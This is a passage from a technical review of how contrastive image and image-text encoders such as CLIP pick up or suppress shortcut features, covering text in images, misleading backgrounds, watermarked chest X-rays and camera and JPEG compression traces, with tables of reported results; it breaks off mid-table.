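The closest natural equivalent of a number code is writing that appears in both a picture and its caption, such as a brand name on a packet. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) argues that CLIP attends to writing because of such captions. It examines LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-caption pairs that had been filtered by an earlier CLIP model. Any preference that model had for pairs with matching text could have carried over into models trained on the collection.

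*Less is More* (2023) found that the distribution of CLIP's loss changed dramatically when only images with no writing in them were included, and took this as a sign that CLIP matches writing better than visual content. Images with writing may also be easier to match to their captions for other reasons. For example, posters and product photographs often have more specific captions than holiday pictures. The change in the loss is therefore consistent with a text shortcut but does not show that writing suppressed other features.

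Captions can contain a shortcut even when every word is relevant. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, studied Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 1.2 million images with long captions. These captions usually open with a one-sentence summary of the picture, followed by details. Matching the summary is often enough to find the right image, so training does less to teach the model the details.

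When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of the test captions, retrieval fell by 9.7%. When they removed the first sentence, which is a summary, it fell by 17.1%. The swap is the cleaner test because it keeps all the information in the caption. But it doesn't separate the effect of Long-CLIP's own training from that of CLIP's earlier training on short captions. Ordinary CLIP models also do worse when the informative sentences come later, for instance after several copies of "This is a photo," so Long-CLIP may have inherited part of the problem. Lavoie and colleagues reduced the problem by training without the summary sentence, but they also moved the remaining text to later positions, so this doesn't fully separate the two causes either.

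*SuperCLIP* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers used a language model to write richer captions for web images. CLIP models trained only on the new captions did worse than models trained on the originals, whereas richer captions should generally help if contrastive training learns everything that images and captions share. One possible reason is that a detailed caption gives the model more easy ways to identify the image. But generated captions also differ from human ones in style and variety, so the result is weak evidence about shortcuts.

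The evidence from medical images is also indirect. Wu and colleagues pretrained encoders on 10,298 microscope images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to recognise a rare form of leukaemia. An objective designed to reduce suppression did better than SimCLR on a separate group of patients, but that group had only 24 people, so a single patient changes accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The comparison also does not show which feature, if any, SimCLR suppressed, so the new objective could have helped for another reason.

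The most controlled test on natural data is the audio experiment described earlier, in which adding speech recordings made a model worse at recognising emotion. The model normally uses only the first 1,024 of its 2,048 output numbers, so *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* checks whether the missing information is in the rest. Using all 2,048 closed only 18% of the gap, which leaves most of the loss unexplained. The model recovered after further training on actors' recordings, which shows that it had not run out of capacity.

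To predict whether a model will learn emotion from a corpus, Tonmoy proposes measuring how often a clip has exactly the same caption as another clip in a random set of 128. The rate was 55.6% for the actors' recordings and 3.8% for the varied clips. A random code would produce the first rate with about 7 bits and the second with about 12. The varied captions resemble one of Bleeker and colleagues' longer codes in that they nearly always identify a clip even without the emotion.

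But the rate of identical captions cannot be the whole explanation. Clips with identical captions also share the same emotion, so recognising it does not help to tell them apart. The differences among the remaining captions seem to matter. Many captions of the actors' recordings contain the same sentence and differ only in emotion, so training on these pairs rewards recognising the emotion. This would also explain why grouping clips with similar scenes did not help, since their captions became more alike but still differed in details other than emotion.

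## Does training on images with text reduce reliance on misleading cues?

Training on images with text can weaken a model's reliance on a cue that the text leaves out, but there is little direct evidence of this on real images. CLIP performs unusually well on some kinds of unfamiliar images, which seems to be due mainly to the variety of its training images and much less to their captions. When a background misleads CLIP, its image encoder has often captured the object too, so the error looks more like spurious reliance than feature suppression.

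### Watermarks on chest X-rays

Palepu and Beam (2022) provide the most direct support in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They added artificial watermarks to chest X-rays and trained an encoder to match the X-rays with radiology reports. They expected the encoder to ignore the watermarks because the reports never mention them.

The X-rays had labels for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and each condition had its own symbol. During training, an image had an 81% chance of showing the symbols for the conditions the patient had, a 9% chance of showing the symbols for the conditions the patient didn't have, and a 10% chance of showing no symbols.

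Palepu and Beam compared this encoder with a supervised classifier that used the same image network, already trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned both on about 2,200 X-rays without watermarks from a second collection and tested them on 234 more. In one version of the test, the symbols appeared on X-rays of patients with the condition, and in another on X-rays of patients without it. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the five conditions. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0.

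| Model trained with watermarks | No marks | Helpful marks | Misleading marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Image-text | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-text, fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Before fine-tuning, the image-text model classified an X-ray by comparing it with typical reports for each condition. Its score of 0.165, far worse than guessing, shows that it still relied mostly on the watermarks. The reports don't mention the watermarks, but they describe the conditions that the watermarks predict. A rule that used only the watermark would have an AUC of 0.86 on the training images. A supervised network trained on images without watermarks scored 0.866 on the test images, so the watermark was about as informative as the lung features available to that network. In the earlier example, the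 hospital tag helped with matching in the same way when the shadow was unreliable.

Fine-tuning helped the image-text model much more than the supervised network. With misleading marks, the image-text model's AUC rose from 0.165 to 0.648, while the supervised network's rose only from 0.001 to 0.012. Palepu and Beam conclude that image-text models "forget" shortcuts more quickly. They suggest that training on detailed reports makes the encoder rely less on the marks than training on yes-or-no labels does.

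The final layer could also explain the result. The image-text encoder got a new one for fine-tuning, while the supervised network kept the layer that had learned to use the symbols. The fine-tuning images had no symbols, so this stage did not penalise the old layer for using them. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on Waterbirds suggest that a supervised encoder with a new final layer might also have lost much of the shortcut, but Palepu and Beam do not report that comparison.

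They also mapped the pixels that most influenced each model, and watermarks changed the image-text model's maps less. But they made these maps before fine-tuning, when watermarks still dominated that model's rankings, so the maps are weak evidence that it didn't rely on the watermarks. When neither model had seen watermarks, the fine-tuned image-text model scored lower on ordinary X-rays than the supervised one (0.812 versus 0.867).

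In their four-page workshop paper, Palepu and Beam tested only one type of planted cue and gave no estimate of how much the results vary between training runs. They acknowledge that their watermarks were probably more predictive than the cues in a typical dataset.

Later medical studies have looked for shortcuts in existing models instead of repeating the comparison. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear melanoma classifier to the representations of WhyLesion-CLIP, an image-text model for skin lesions. The classifier treated a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When they made the images redder, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. They then retrained the classifier after adding random amounts of "redness" to the representations, which cut the fall on melanomas from about 21 points to 5.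 The encoder stayed the same, so this fault was spurious reliance that a better classifier could largely repair.

A cue that reports do mention is harder for image-text training to remove. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model that takes both images and text had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that a doctor already suspected illness. Radiology reports often list such devices, so matching images with reports would reward an encoder for detecting them. The test did not compare the model with a supervised one, so it can't show whether text made the problem better or worse.

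### Separating CLIP's captions from its images

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it is hard to say why it keeps its accuracy on unusual images such as sketches. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

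A more accurate model usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, so they measured effective robustness,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new test set that one would expect of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If ordinary models lose 12 points on a new test set and an equally accurate CLIP model loses 6, then CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

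Fang and colleagues isolated the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match the photographs with this text and another, with the same image network, to predict the ImageNet labels. On most of the new test sets, the two models followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

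They then tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a dataset on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. They took a SimCLR encoder trained on the photographs alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of them, labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

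The other possible explanations also failed. Testing more than a hundred prompt variations produced no real gain, and neither did training SimCLR and similar methods on ImageNet. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, which rules out dataset size alone as the explanation. Fang and colleagues conclude that the kind of images matters most, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection.

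Close matches between training and test images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by pruning a large web collection until its images were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's are. CLIP's accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms on sketches, by 6% on artworks and other renditions, and by less on the other test sets.

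Among results from image-text models, these experiments give the best support for the third position, that data decides the outcome. But they don't show that captions can never help, because the theory of Xue and colleagues needs captions that describe the object in detail, and Flickr users often write captions that describe little of what is in the picture. The model trained on the recovered captions was also much less accurate than its supervised counterpart (31.5% against 48.7% on ImageNet), which makes small differences in robustness hard to detect. And a sketch differs from a photograph in many ways, so good accuracy on sketches is weak evidence of how much a model relies on any particular misleading cue.

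### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test for one such cue, the background. They argued that the usual test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and so may overstate CLIP's robustness. Their own test, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran a CLIP model on the photographs, and kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

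Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. Wang and colleagues found that supervised ImageNet models generally had smaller drops, the opposite of what earlier tests had suggested. The table pairs models with similar accuracy on the easy group:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| Supervised ResNet-18 | 74.4% | 56.1% | 18.3 |
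| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.6 |

The supervised model has no advantage in the first pair, a clear one in the middle pair and a small one in the last. The training data also matters. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's data scored 73.2% on the easy group and 53.2% on the hard one. Across the CLIP models, larger networks and more carefully filtered data were associated with smaller drops, but adding more data did not reliably help.

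The comparison with supervised models is somewhat biased against CLIP. The test uses backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, and models with similar training data are likely to share its failures. A test built from an ImageNet model's failures would probably favour CLIP. The supervised models also had the advantage of training on the exact classes used in the test. CounterAnimal is therefore evidence that CLIP relies on misleading cues of its own, but weaker evidence that it relies on more such cues than supervised models do.

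Wang and colleagues also prove that CLIP's objective can favour the background. They use nearly the same simplified model as Xue and colleagues but reach a less favourable result because they assume a stronger background. In Xue and colleagues' example, the background and the animal are equally strong, and CLIP recognises 69% of cows on sand. With the same variation among cows, Wang and colleagues' theorem applies when the background is at least 1.5 times as strong as the animal. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is then at most about 50%, and at most about 31% if the background is twice as strong. The two theorems are compatible, and the prominence of the background in a real photograph determines which one describes it.

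They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of objects whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with captions had no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour. But each caption described the object only by its class name, and Xue and colleagues' theory also predicts no benefit from such captions.

### How much of the drop is due to backgrounds

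CounterAnimal attributes the whole drop in accuracy to the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) object that the two groups of photographs may also differ in pose, distance and viewpoint. For instance, flamingos against the sky are often in a different pose from flamingos in water.

One analysis of what causes CLIP's errors divides each picture into regions whose parts the encoder represents similarly. It then blocks the encoder's access to one region at a time and measures how far the picture's similarity to the predicted label falls. If the regions that cause the largest drops lie outside the animal, the analysis counts the error as background-driven.

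They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. That is 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so these errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, for example by classifying a jaguar as a cheetah.

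This method probably underestimates the role of the background because it looks only at errors. Snow may help CLIP tell a polar bear from other bears. Without it, CLIP may still recognize a bear on grass but choose the wrong species. The analysis would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the change of background caused it. The method also misses correct answers that depend on the background, such as Agarwal and colleagues' example of CLIP identifying a water bird from the surrounding water.

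*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by separating the object from its background before classification. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps between the easy and hard groups stayed at around 10% and 6%. If the separation works well, the background can't be the main cause of those gaps. This supports the objection for these two models, though not necessarily for weaker ones.

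Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 different backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 24 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals, though some classes barely changed and others lost more than 50 points. Editing errors may explain part of the drop. The team then tested 18 CLIP-style models, including versions of SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder that Google released in 2025. The table shows some of the results on the changed backgrounds. The last column is calculated from the other two.

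| Model | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| DataComp, ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| DataComp, ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
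| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

All the later models are more accurate than OpenAI's, but several make more background-driven errors, and both SigLIP 2 models in the table do so even as a share of all pictures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend carefully filtered training data such as DataComp, yet the DataComp ViT-B/32 did worse on this measure than OpenAI's model with the same patch size. Patch size also seems to matter. ViT-B/16 models, which divide the image into patches 16 pixels wide, usually relied less on the background than ViT-B/32 models, whose patches are 32 pixels wide. When the researchers made the objects smaller, the background-driven share of errors rose to 28–51%, depending on the model.

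### Writing in pictures and ambiguous words

Training with captions also creates new shortcuts, such as matching a picture to its caption by the text they share. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* found text in about 55% of the images in LAION-2B. About 15% of all caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30% counting near matches.

The researchers then painted over the writing and measured the similarity that OpenAI's CLIP gave each image and its caption. Removing the words that also appeared in the caption lowered the average from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over areas of similar shape, taken from the writing in other images, lowered it only to 0.334. The LAION-2B filter had kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28, so the matching words accounted for well over half of the average margin above this threshold. The filter therefore favoured pairs with matching text.

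The researchers also trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B. The models trained on captions that repeat the text in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. This looks like feature suppression in natural data. But zero-shot tests, like Bleeker and colleagues' retrieval scores, can't show whether the image encoder had stopped representing the objects.

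Dreyer and colleagues examined how such failures arise in existing CLIP models. They split the image representation into thousands of components and estimated how much each contributes to the similarity between an image and a prompt. They treated a component as suspicious if it contributed far more to a wrong match than it usually does to correct ones. After checking the suspicious components by hand, they listed 76 failures from words with several meanings (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine), 78 from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 from text in the image and 57 from spurious correlations.

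The researchers compared prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image representations. The prompts were more robust to spurious correlations, but much worse with ambiguous words and with writing. The choice of cases partly explains both results. They found the language failures by looking for mistakes that prompts make, while the spurious correlations included 50 known artefacts of ImageNet, the dataset used to train the linear classifiers.

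Longer class descriptions and prompt templates raised the AUC for separating true matches from false ones by 0.15 for ambiguous words and 0.12 for writing. For spurious correlations, the AUC changed by −0.005, which is within the margin of error. Better wording can therefore clarify what a prompt means, but it did not stop CLIP from using a misleading visual cue.

### What CLIP's encoder keeps and what its classifier uses

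CLIP does better on Waterbirds than the self-supervised encoders described earlier, but the background still clearly affects its predictions. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP's worst-group accuracy of 70.1% is far above SimCLR's 43.8%, though CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures and SimCLR only on Waterbirds.

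Several results suggest that CLIP's encoder has the information it needs in such cases. In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs. It recognised about 42% of spiders on beaches, but 90% when the background was removed. The encoder had evidently learned what spiders look like, but its representation of the full picture may still not capture the spider, since removing the beach also changes the image it has to represent.

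A linear probe on unaltered pictures is a more direct test. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, fitted probes to CLIP's representations of celebrity faces for 29 attributes that correlate with gender. Following the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, they used group labels to give more weight to rare combinations of attribute and gender. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 75% for more than 25 of the attributes and 95% for the best five, so CLIP had not suppressed the useful feature for most attributes. Lower accuracy on the few others could reflect partial suppression or labels that are hard to judge, since some attributes, such as narrow eyes, are subtle.

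Part of the problem in zero-shot use comes from the text prompts. Dai and Joshi found that the prompt "a photo of a camel" was more similar to pictures of empty deserts than to pictures of empty pastures, while "a photo of a cow" was more similar to the pastures. A zero-shot classifier that uses these prompts therefore gives weight to the desert even if the image encoder represents the camel well.

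Results on linear probes appear to conflict. Dai and Joshi recommend them as a remedy for misleading cues, but Dreyer and colleagues found linear classifiers less robust to such cues than prompts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports Dreyer and colleagues' finding. It compared accuracy on images with strong and weak spurious cues, and found that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after researchers fitted a linear classifier to its frozen encoder using ImageNet labels.

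The likely explanation is again the data used to fit the classifier. ImageNet's labels correlate with its usual backgrounds, while Dai and Joshi's weighting largely removed the link between attribute and gender. A classifier built from prompts is not fitted to the labelled dataset, so it avoids that dataset's particular shortcuts, but it carries the associations in CLIP's training captions. The same frozen encoder can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the classifier, and an evaluation that uses only prompts can mistake reliance on spurious cues for feature suppression.

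## Camera and compression traces in image encoders

Photographs carry faint traces of how people took and saved them. JPEG compression leaves small errors in the fine detail, sharpening exaggerates edges, and every camera has its own lens, sensor and processing. In tests on released encoders, those trained to match photographs with captions kept more of these traces than those trained to match two crops of one photograph. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agreement between views removes what only one view contains. Captions rarely mention cameras or compression, so matching photographs with captions should discard the traces, while two crops come from the same camera and file, so the traces can help match them.

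### Reading the camera from a frozen encoder

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025): 24 contrastive vision-language models (versions of CLIP and SigLIP), 11 supervised classifiers, and 12 models from the DINO and MoCo families, which train on views of the same photograph without captions.

The compression test used ImageNet photographs, each saved with one of six JPEG settings chosen at random. A linear probe was trained to identify the setting from the frozen representation. Because the choice was random, the content of the picture gave no help, and guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The best vision-language models exceeded 80% on this task, and also on telling apart three degrees of sharpening and three degrees of resizing. Some supervised networks did well too, mostly those with the ConvNeXt architecture,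 while the self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

Researchers can't randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph, so the camera tests needed more care. Night photographs, for example, often use a high sensor sensitivity, so a probe might predict the sensitivity just by recognising night. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs that still had the camera's record of its settings. To stop probes from relying on image content, they blanked out the central 95% of each picture, which left a frame too thin for recognising objects. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and the test data.

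Every vision-language model could still identify the camera's manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11.1%. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder reached 30%.

These gaps are smaller than those first published. In the conference version of *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, SigLIP and the self-supervised encoders recovered much less about the camera than the other vision-language models did. The researchers later used the same resizing and cropping for all encoders, and masked the pictures after cropping. Masking left only the frame of each picture visible, and encoders that crop the edges of their input may previously have lost part of it. The compression tests are unaffected because they used no masking.

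### Neighbours from the same kind of camera

A probe shows that a trace is present, but not that it matters. Ramos and colleagues therefore also looked up the ten most similar photographs to each Flickr photograph and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not:

| Encoder | Trained on | Neighbours with the same camera type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | Images and captions | 70.0% |
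| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | Views of one image | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | Views of one image | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Labels | 53.1% |

The chance rate is 50% if the two types are equally common among the photographs searched. But these photographs were not masked, and according to the documentation for the *FlickrExif* dataset, camera settings may correlate with content. If people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras, an encoder that ignored the camera completely would still score above 50%. DINOv2's 54.1% could easily come from this. CLIP's 70.0% is harder to explain that way, though CLIP might sort pictures more by the subjects that differ between phones and other cameras. SigLIP scores barely above MoCo v3.

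Traces can also change which object an encoder appears to recognise. Ramos and colleagues labelled ImageNet test pictures by a vote among their ten nearest training pictures, and varied which training pictures shared the test picture's JPEG setting. Accuracy was higher when only pictures of the right class shared it than when only pictures of the wrong classes did. In one example with a vision-language ConvNeXt, four of the ten neighbours belonged to the right class when all pictures had the same setting, eight when only the right class shared the test picture's setting, and two when only the wrong classes did. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language models were again the most sensitive.

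When the settings were random, however, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when they were all the same. A trace therefore does harm mainly when it is associated with the wrong class, much as a background does.

The last test used 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a modern smartphone and the other with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. This was harder when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, and one encoder fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The older cameras date from 2014 or earlier, so the effect would probably be smaller between two current phones.

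### Why captions let the traces in

A caption can be informative about a camera without naming it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied about 40 million captioned web images with camera records. Photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs with captions about plots of land, and pictures of birds and of kitchens differed in exposure time. An encoder that detects a long focal length can therefore favour captions about football, just as the hospital tag in the earlier example helped to predict a diagnosis mentioned in the report.

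Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between JPEG settings and object classes using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link). It was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the traces. This is consistent with the link causing the sensitivity, but the two collections also differ in many other ways.

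The controlled version is more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed all of ImageNet using 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They applied that setting to a chosen share of the class's images and a random setting to the rest. When the settings are equally common, this share equals Cramér's V. They then trained supervised networks on these images.

When the training pictures had no link between JPEG setting and class, a probe identified the setting barely better than chance, and less accurately than it did with a network trained on the original pictures. As the link grew stronger, the probe identified the setting more accurately, and the setting had more influence on which class the network's representation favoured. A strong link lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures and raised it on test pictures with the same link. At the strongest link, the representations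 of two classes shown in the paper were almost completely mixed, and the pictures were separated by compression instead.

Networks trained with the JPEG link also revealed more about how much a picture had been resized, who made the camera and what aperture it used, although none of these traces had a planted link. Probes could easily read compression from the early layers of every network tested. In deeper layers, it became harder to read in the ordinary network but easier in the network trained with a strong link. This suggests that an ordinary network detects such low-level detail and then discards part of it, and that the link removes the incentive to discard it.

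To study networks that learn from captions instead of labels, Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million images from Re-LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and described each photograph's camera by manufacturer, aperture, exposure and sensor sensitivity. The first set was a random sample, in which Cramér's V between topic and camera was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings, which raised the value to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166.

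They trained a network on each set with CLIP's loss. The stronger correlation consistently made traces interfere more with recognition, and the weaker one tended to make them interfere less. The encoder trained on the weakly correlated set also recognised objects best, and the one trained on the strongly correlated set recognised them worst. Two other architectures gave similar results.

A probe's accuracy in predicting the camera and processing settings did not follow this order as clearly. Stojnić and colleagues treat interference as the more important sign, which is reasonable if the concern is wrong answers, but this leaves the mechanism uncertain. A stronger correlation may make the encoder store more about the camera, or it may only make the encoder give more weight to what it already stores when it compares pictures. The sets also differ in how varied the subjects are for any one camera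 setting, which could itself affect object recognition. Because 0.166 is still a correlation, the experiment does not show what captions would do to traces that reveal nothing about the subject.

### Blur, colour jitter and greyscale

Most encoders trained on multiple views of the same photograph are less sensitive to camera traces than CLIP, even though these traces could help them match the views. Augmentation is probably the reason. Blur removes the fine detail that holds much of the trace, and random colour changes disturb the relation between colour channels. Because training augments each view separately, the traces left in one view may not match those left in the other. CLIP's training uses much milder augmentations, and pairing images with captions leaves the pixels unchanged.

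Stojnić and colleagues add that encoders like DINO gain less from a link between cameras and subjects because they have no labels or captions to predict. They can still learn camera and compression traces, because a trace that survives the augmentations helps to match the views.

Ramos and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation directly. They trained CLIP-style models on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, with and without the colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur that DINOv2 uses, and kept the loss and data the same. The augmentations made processing settings much harder for probes to recover, and those settings interfered much less with object recognition. Camera settings also became harder to recover, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. The results were similar whether training started from scratch or from an existing model.

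On ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues varied the augmentations for a supervised network. Adding blur alone noticeably reduced the network's sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Adding colour jitter, greyscale and blur together greatly reduced both. Removing individual distortions from the standard recipe usually made the network more sensitive.

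### A correction after training

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so Stojnić and colleagues also developed a correction for finished ones. They freeze the encoder and add one linear layer $f$, which turns each representation $x$ into another of the same size. A classifier $h$ then tries to predict the JPEG setting from the output. Training alternates between improving $h$ and adjusting $f$ to defeat it. For $N$ pictures with settings $m_i$ drawn from $M$ possible ones, the layer minimises

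$$
\begin{aligned}
&-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log \sigma(z_i \cdot x_i/\tau) - \frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ m_i=m_j}} \log \sigma(-z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)\\
&+ \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac{1}{M}\,\big\|\,h(z_i)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $z_i=f(x_i)$ is the new representation of picture $i$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. The first term keeps the new representation close to the old one. The second pushes apart pictures that have the same JPEG setting. The third is smallest when $h$ considers every setting equally likely. The method needs to know how each training picture was compressed, which is easy to arrange by recompressing it, but it needs no labels for the objects.

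The correction reduced sensitivity in CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and supervised networks. The next table compares it with the augmentations on one supervised ImageNet network. "Distraction" is how many percentage points higher object accuracy is when the right class shares the test picture's JPEG setting than when the wrong classes do.

| | JPEG setting identified | Camera make identified | Object accuracy | JPEG distraction |
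| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 |
| Extra augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 |
| Correction after training | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 |

Using both removed most of the distraction but lowered object accuracy by 1.7 points. The traces remained partly readable, with accuracy above the chance rates of 16.7% for JPEG settings and 11.1% for makes. Their influence on similarity changed most. An invertible linear layer does not change the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, so the correction probably works by shrinking the directions that hold the traces until a probe can no longer use them well.

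Less sensitive encoders often did better on altered versions of ImageNet. For example, the extra augmentations raised a supervised network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. This is weak evidence that camera traces had been the problem, because training with greyscale and blur should help with sketches anyway. The correction after training changes less, and it also helped in many cases, mostly for the encoders that had been most sensitive, though it sometimes hurt DINOv2.

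### Objective, data or augmentation

Ramos and colleagues tested 24 vision-language models and 23 other encoders, and no model in the first group shares a training set with any in the second. The vision-language models learned from large captioned web collections, and the others from ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or DINOv2's own image collection. The two groups also differed in augmentation, and often in architecture and input size. So the ranking cannot show that matching images with captions makes an encoder sensitive to cameras. SigLIP is another reason for caution, because it trains on captions without heavy augmentation but encodes less about JPEG settings than some other vision-language models.

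In controlled experiments, changing the augmentations while keeping the loss and data fixed made a large difference to processing traces. So did changing the correlation between traces and subjects while keeping the loss and augmentations fixed. Both results support the position that views and data decide the outcome. No one has yet trained one encoder on pairs of views and another on pairs of images and captions, using the same photographs and augmentations, so captions might even reduce these traces compared with an equally mild form of view matching. The evidence does show that an encoder can encode a trace that no caption mentions.

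### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Reducing sensitivity to JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to cameras. Stojnić and colleagues point out that *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite for visible shortcuts, where reducing reliance on one increased reliance on another. Li and colleagues built pictures of cars in which the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues don't match the car. The last two rows use a method that gives more weight to groups with a high loss, where the groups are defined by only one of the cues.

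| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighted by background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
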